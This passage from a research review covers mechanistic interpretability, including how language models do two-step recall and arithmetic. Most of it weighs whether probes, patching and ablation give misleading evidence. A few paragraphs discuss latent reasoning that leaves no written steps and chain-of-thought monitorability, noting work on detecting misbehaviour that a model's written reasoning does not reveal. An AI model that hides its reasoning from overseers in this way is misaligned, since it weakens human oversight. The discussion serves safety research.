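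This order creates a problem because each layer of an ordinary Transformer has its own weights. A model may have stored the fact about Lennon's wife in early layers, which is enough to complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". In the longer question, "Lennon" may reach the last position only after those layers, too late for the model to use the fact stored there.

Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They stored a vector from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the early layers process information already computed by the later layer. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had first answered incorrectly, depending on the model and the position, some choice of layers produced the right answer.

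These percentages are upper estimates of what more layers would achieve, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked. A model with 40 layers has 780 such pairs, and the researchers could tell whether one worked only because they knew the answer. The evidence that the first step happens late is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed questions and at 8.9 in successful ones, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in the failures. In Llama 3 8B, it was also recoverable equally often in failed and successful questions, so many failures probably occur after the model has found the bridge entity.

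### When models skip the middle step

The questions in this study state both relations, which may lead a model to handle them one at a time. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) usually left the relations out. Its prompts gave ten examples of inputs and outputs, such as film titles followed by years, and the model had to infer that it should give the birth year of the film's director. The 18 tasks involved facts, translation, arithmetic, and changes to words or colours.

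A language model that can do both steps of a question separately may still fail to combine them. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which this happens. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. On four representative tasks, it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, but it didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

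Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined cases the model got right. They used the logit lens, which multiplies the vector at each layer by the model's final matrix to show which words the model would rank highest if it stopped there. The word for the intermediate value scores 1 at a layer where it ranks first, 1/2 where it ranks second, and so on.

| Task | Example | Intermediate value in the 3B model |
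|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico | Clearly visible |
| Film's director, then birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 | Not visible |
| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 | Varies between examples |

In 82% of individual cases the result was clear, with the highest score at any layer either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The model therefore seems to use both mechanisms, and which one it used was only weakly related to its accuracy on a task ($r^2 = 0.22$).

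The arrangement of the model's vectors predicted the choice better. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of the input and $u(y)$ the vector that the final matrix uses to score the answer $y$. For each task, the researchers looked for a single shift $t$ that takes every input close to its answer:

$$u\big(g(f(x))\big) \approx e(x) + t$$

They fitted the shift $t$ to 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better a single shift worked for a task, the less often the intermediate value appeared ($r^2 = 0.65$ over 12 tasks). Four other models gave similar results. One interpretation is that training turned some pairs of steps, such as going from a film to its director's birth year, into single operations, and the model composes steps only where it has no such operation.

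The correlation may be explained by how the answers are split into tokens. The test used only the first token of the answer, and Llama 3 splits a year such as 1942 into "194" and "2". Many directors' birth years share their first token, so one shift can come close to most of these answers without containing much information about particular films. Spanish antonyms have much more varied first tokens. The logit lens may also miss an intermediate value in some tasks, although a second method of reading the vectors gave similar results.

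The direct mechanism, if real, could be a general operation rather than a list of memorised answers, with one shift that works for a whole class of inputs. It could work for a new film if the film's embedding contained the right information. It would be weaker on new pairs of steps. A model that finds a director's birth year by first identifying the director from the film might also be able to find the director's birthplace without practising that combination, but a model with only the shift for birth years could not. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional mechanism to generalise better, but they did not test this. As with a probe, finding an intermediate value doesn't prove that the model uses it.

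### Sums without the usual steps

In arithmetic, a model can break a problem into parts that differ from the steps a person would take. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum while another computes its last digit. The last-digit features work like an addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate is about 92, the only nearby number ending in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

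Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues describe a similar mixture in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). In several open models, individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a number within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. The model gets a sum right when enough of these neurons raise the score of the correct answer, although none of them computes the sum itself.

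This is a third possibility besides following the steps and memorising the answer. The model applies partial rules in parallel, and none of them depends on another's result. The rules can still be reusable. A table for last digits needs only 100 entries to cover numbers of any length, and Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the same features were active outside explicit sums, for example when the model predicted the year of a journal volume. But a slightly low estimate could turn 95 into 85, a kind of mistake that would happen with the school method only if somebody forgot to carry.

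Two arithmetic tasks in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study are consistent with this. Both require the model to add a number and then double the result, but whether the intermediate value appeared in the model depended on whether the number was 10 or 100. If the model used a single routine for "add, then double", the number should not make this difference.

### Learning to combine facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts so that the combinations would be new to the models. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. These successes must involve some composition, because no text could have contained the combined answer. The failures show that the ability depends on how a model learned the facts, whereas a program that looks up records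 would treat old and new records alike.

Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this dependence in small Transformers trained from scratch. They continued training long after the models had memorised the training data. Eventually the models became accurate on new two-step questions, a delayed improvement known as grokking, and a circuit formed that retrieves the bridge entity in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. But an ordinary Transformer could do this only with facts that had appeared in other two-step questions during training. When a fact appeared only by itself, training did not encourage the model to store it in the higher layers, where the second step takes place. Biran and colleagues inferred the same difficulty in large models.

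One remedy is to use the same weights in lower and higher layers, so that a fact learned in either is available in both. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a model gains from the long training, using 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact individually, but 2,000 of these facts never appeared in its two-step questions. The test questions used these held-out facts.

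The model answered its training questions correctly after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, the correct bridge entity began to appear in the middle layers for the test questions too. The model used it reliably for the second step of the question only after about 1,000,000 training steps.

He and colleagues then trained another model on two-step questions that used each held-out fact in the same position as in the test but paired it with other facts, so the test combinations were still new. This model learned to answer them within 300,000 steps, and whenever it was right, the bridge entity appeared in its middle layers. They conclude that the reasoning path exists early for well-practised facts, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it over long training rather than creating a new way of reasoning. The evidence doesn't establish that the two models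 use identical paths, because the logit lens shows only that the same bridge entity appears in both.

A third model got extra practice with the held-out facts only as the second step of a question. Its accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the right bridge entity did not appear in its middle layers when it answered correctly. The researchers call this fake grokking.

The most useful test for systematicity came after training, when He and colleagues taught the models 2,000 further facts individually and asked two-step questions about them. If a model with the circuit had already learned that Michelle was born in 1964 and was then taught that she is Barack's wife, it could often answer right away when asked what year Barack's wife was born. But if it had learned about the marriage first and the year second, it retrieved Michelle but not the year, and it needed much more training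 before it could use new facts in the second step. The model with fake grokking learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

The first half of the circuit is fairly general, but the second half works mainly for facts that the model used there during training. These results come from small models with shared weights answering very regular questions about an invented world, so they don't establish that large language models have the same limit.

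### What newer models do without writing the steps

A model can avoid the problem of late steps by writing "Texas" before it answers, because the written word passes through all the layers again. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which writes out intermediate steps, had a compositionality gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that combine unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Such combinations are unlikely to appear in existing texts, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

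| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have remained.

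The older failure rates are therefore a poor guide to newer models. Direct mappings are unlikely to explain these successes, because a model would need a separate one for each odd combination, such as from chemical elements to Nobel laureates. But Greenblatt tested only behaviour, so the results don't show whether the newer models use the two-stage path that Biran and colleagues found.

Recalling two separate facts and adding them is apparently much easier for language models than using a computed result to recall another fact. On questions that ask for the sum of two recalled numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number was that sum, Gemini's accuracy fell to 36.0% and Opus's to 7.3%.

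Greenblatt also put all the relevant facts into the prompt as tables, so that each step only required finding a matching entry. When the problem and tables were repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of four-step questions. Models can follow much longer chains when they look up facts in the prompt than when they recall them from memory. We would expect this if the main obstacle is having each fact available in the right layers, because attention heads in many layers can read a table in the prompt.

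A shortage of layers cannot be the only cause of failure, because adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The count gives the model more positions to work in but no more layers. The model may use the extra positions to try several retrievals in parallel, though nobody has traced the mechanism.

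Better training on ordinary text also seems to help. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their perplexity before further training is lower, meaning that they predict text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. Some changes to the architecture help too. According to a report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in an early layer becomes available again after the first step. Looping would do routinely what back-patching did in the older models only when researchers chose the right layers, but it would not by itself remove the weakness with newly learned facts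 that He and colleagues found in models with shared weights.

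## Could the compositional picture be an artefact of the methods?

Most of what researchers know about two-step recall, binding and variables in Transformers comes from probes, patching and ablation. Each method can mislead them about which parts a model has and which it uses. Researchers also usually choose tasks that have a compositional solution.

### Values that a model contains but does not use

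Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small Transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The model reads a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from zero on the right, and has to output

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The formula suggests an algorithm that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down, and takes the remainder after division by $B$. Three ten-layer models averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data.

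Probes seemed to confirm the algorithm. At the token for $D$, a linear probe could recover $B^D$ in the earliest layer ($R^2 = 1.00$) and $N/B^D$ two layers later ($R^2 = 0.96$). The final answer became readable late, at the output positions.

The output positions read $D$ from the token for $D$, but not the quotient $N/B^D$, which is also stored there. Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing only what this token passes to the output positions, using prompts that differed in a single input. When only $D$ differed, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. When only $N$ or only $B$ differed, it kept its original answer every time. If the output positions used the quotient, changing $N$ or $B$ should also have changed the answer. $N$ and $B$ reach the output positions mostly by separate routes.

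The model may still divide at the output positions, where nobody has traced the computation. The experiment shows only that the answer does not depend on the quotient the probes found.

A probe could also read the intermediate values fairly well before training, in some cases almost as well as afterwards. For the quotient at the token for $D$, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and 1. A linear formula using only $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached an $R^2$ of just 0.50, so a network with random weights must already mix its inputs in ways that a probe can use.

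*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such cases. Its title refers to an experiment in which standard analyses of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. According to the paper, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Darade and Thorat do not conclude that researchers should give up probing, since the probes supplied a clear hypothesis for the patching experiment to test. But findings that rest only on reading vectors need more caution, including those from Zhang, Shen and colleagues' probe for patterns such as ABBA and the intermediate answers that Khandelwal and Pavlick read with the logit lens. The Texas example is safer because it also includes interventions.

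### Patching along an unused direction

To show that a model encodes a name separately from a role, researchers have to patch only part of a vector, often its component along a single direction, rather than the whole vector. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the resulting patch can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

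Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is −1 for one sentence and 1 for another, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 for both sentences, but later components would respond if it changed. We now patch from $a = (1, 0)$ into $b = (-1, 0)$ along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

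The second coordinate is now 1, which it isn't for either sentence, so the output may change. Replacing the whole vector would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. The patch works because $v$ combines a coordinate that distinguishes the sentences with one that affects the output, although neither coordinate does both.

MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one of these layers to carry the position signal of the indirect-object circuit, although earlier work had found no significant contribution from that layer. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's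 output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Patching along it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so on average the preference reversed in favour of the wrong name. The reduction was 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name-mover heads do not read, and 123.6% when the whole vector was patched. This criticism therefore does not undermine the evidence for a position signal in GPT-2 small.

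Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which some of them had developed. They point out that the patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that this standard is too strict, because several components often contribute to one signal, and three with this effect would together be enough to change the answer. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply return the other prompt's answer.

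They also argue that the test for illusions can reject a correct direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. The third hidden value carries the signal, but removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the effect.

This figure depends on whether one rescales the remaining part to length 1. With rescaling, that part keeps the whole effect, but so does the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because this network's output depends on its hidden values along only one direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40%, more than the correct one. The test therefore fails in the toy network either way, although this is weak evidence about a layer that writes to 768 dimensions.

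Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use a simpler check: they compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole vector. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the output the other way. In six small language models, a direction trained in the usual way had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film review, patching the whole vector at a verb moved the model's verdict 9% of the way towards its verdict on another review, while patching the learned direction moved it 86%.

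Much of this excess comes from the training objective, which rewards directions for having as large an effect as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole vector's effect, the directions' effects stayed close to it. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction isolates something the model uses.

Many of the binding experiments avoid this problem because they don't train a direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced whole vectors at the last token. Feng and Steinhardt calculated binding IDs by averaging differences between vectors, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that average differences, which need no training, mostly had about the same effect as whole vectors. The problem is more likely to affect claims that a model stores two properties separately when those claims depend on a trained direction.

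### When other components compensate for a missing one

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because later components may make up for its absence. GPT-2 small's backup name-mover heads do this in the indirect-object task. Suppose a name-mover head adds 3 to the correct name's score, and a backup head adds 2 only when the name-mover is missing. Removing the name-mover then lowers the score by only 1. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found this kind of self-repair in large language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats self-repair as part of a wider problem, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

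Self-repair can hide reuse. If two tasks depend on the same head but only one has a backup for it, the head will seem to matter only for the other.

Self-repair is not a concern when removing a component destroys an ability. Removing each of the three groups of heads that Yang and colleagues tested had this effect, and their comparison with less relevant heads makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

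Researchers can prevent self-repair by holding later components at their normal activity while they remove a head, but this measures only the head's direct contribution. If they know which heads are its backups, they can also remove them all together. But a recovered score does not always mean the head has a backup, because weaker copy suppression can have the same effect.

### Several explanations of the same behaviour

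Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

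The researchers found many parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and several consistent interpretations of each part. They also tested two candidate algorithms using interchange interventions, and each matched the network perfectly in several different places. Incompatible explanations therefore met the field's criteria equally well.

These networks were not Transformers, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so no further input can distinguish two explanations that predict the same outputs for all four. In language tasks, rival explanations usually make different predictions for some inputs. For example, the chains of functions used by Willkomm and colleagues distinguish a model that applies rules from one that fills in familiar patterns.

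Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation. Researchers could instead accept any explanation that helps them predict or control a model. Such an explanation may be enough for some practical purposes, but it doesn't settle whether the model is compositional, because it may not show whether the model uses a rule or a table of stored answers.

In larger models, researchers can't list every explanation, so their results depend on how they search. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained Transformers with 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short proofs in the formal language Lean. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. They measured overlap by dividing the number of items that two circuits share by the number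 that occur in either.

| What they compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Top ten attention heads, equal scores ranked by the order in which the software lists heads | 0.666 |
| Top ten attention heads, equal scores ranked at random | 0.028 |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 |
| Top ten groups of connections, chosen by chance with the same scores | 0.155 |

The first two rows use the same circuits and the same scores, but one would suggest that the two models share most of their important heads, and the other that they share almost none. This doesn't contradict the 78% overlap Merullo and colleagues found between two tasks, because they compared tasks within one model. It does mean that an overlap figure is hard to interpret without a rule for ties and a comparison with chance.

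Some of Sheng and Fu's results were more stable. They trained the models on proofs that need one rule and proofs that combine several, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from p and q. For each combined proof, they found the components in its circuit that were not in the circuits for its separate rules. Removing these components from the sparse model reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the type of proof. Accuracy on the corresponding single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

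The model thus needs extra components to combine rules. These components could be a general mechanism for placing one rule inside another, or a separate solution for each combination. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the model uses the same ones for different pairs of rules.

### Routes that are visible but unimportant

Some newer architectures make part of the routing visible. Attention residuals replace the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of earlier states, and the model learns the weights. The block version groups layers to save memory. Researchers might hope to read the flow of information from these weights without experiments.

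*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Each of 200 prompts listed key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. Javadov removed one source of information at a time, scaled up the remaining weights to compensate, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

| Source | Average weight, attention layers | Fall when removed | Average weight, MLP layers | Fall when removed |
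|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight was not the most important one in either kind of layer. In the MLP layers, the embedding received less than half as much weight as the current block but had about five times as much effect. The most recent finished block had no detectable effect, though it received almost a tenth of the weight.

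As a control, Javadov ran an ordinary model of the same size through the same software, using a fixed rule to set the routing weights. The software still reported routing weights, with 84% on the current block, but these came from the rule and not from anything the model had learned.

The experiment is limited to one trained model, which answered only 54% of the four-option questions correctly. A source may also seem unimportant because others can replace it, as with self-repair. Still, we should expect weights and effects to differ, because a component's contribution depends on both the weight and the vector it moves. The same applies to ordinary attention patterns, which is why the test for induction heads includes copying.

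### Tasks with compositional answers

Researchers like tasks whose correct solution they can write down in advance. Darade and Thorat chose arithmetic because the relations in ordinary language are rarely precise enough to define a candidate algorithm. The tasks about names, boxes and drinks have the same advantage. They use templates whose slots the researcher fills with interchangeable words, so the best explanation of a model that succeeds will probably involve slots and fillers. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing candidate algorithms, and that earlier work had proposed a few by hand. Researchers will not find a non-compositional algorithm unless someone proposes it as a candidate.

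The choice of comparison sentences can also affect which heads seem necessary. Sheng and Fu point out that swapping the two names in an indirect-object sentence can implicate different heads than changing the template. Testing a component on a narrow task may also mislead researchers about its function, as happened with the negative name-movers in GPT-2 small.

Selection can't explain the whole compositional picture, because the same methods have often found uncompositional mechanisms in tasks with a compositional solution. Examples are the line-1 shortcut in the assignment programs, the REMOVE tag that doesn't depend on the box, and the partial rules for addition. These results would be hard to explain if the methods only reflected the researchers' expectations.

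The bias is more serious for claims about how common compositional processing is. Many studies keep only examples that the model answers correctly, and researchers may be less likely to publish a circuit they could not interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gained satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for only a minority of prompts, and we have no reason to assume that the model processes the rest the same way.

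### What researchers now expect, and what would strengthen a claim

Two of the leading interpretability teams no longer aim mainly to explain models in full. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test in practice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now prioritises safety work that should be useful within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning does not reveal. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

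Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It attributes much of the apparent tangle in an early, much-studied vision model to flaws in the architecture and weak tools, not to superposition. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding single neurons would not show how a model combines what they represent.

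A claim that a model processes something compositionally doesn't require a complete explanation, but it does need good controls. Suppose researchers claim that a model answers "John loves Mary. The lover is" by using separate representations of names and roles. Five controls would make the claim much stronger:

1. **Untrained and partly trained models.** The researchers should run the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and on versions saved during training. A probe for the lover means little if it works almost as well before the model has learned anything.
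2. **One change at a time.** They should patch from sentences that differ only in the lover, only in the person loved, or only in the verb. If a direction encodes the lover's name, only the first of these changes should affect the answer.
3. **The whole vector.** They should report the effect of patching the whole vector next to that of any trained direction, and treat a larger effect of the direction as a warning.
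4. **A named rival.** Before the experiment, they should state the best explanation that doesn't involve roles, such as repeating the first name, and choose sentences for which the two explanations predict different answers. Tang, Zhao and colleagues did something similar with REMOVE.
5. **Other texts.** They should test the mechanism on passives, pronouns, unfamiliar names and ordinary prose, and include the cases that the model gets wrong.

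The first four are practical for almost any model with public weights, though part of the first also requires training checkpoints. The fifth takes more work because ordinary prose is not labelled with who loves whom, and it is often hard to write a matching sentence that differs in only one respect.
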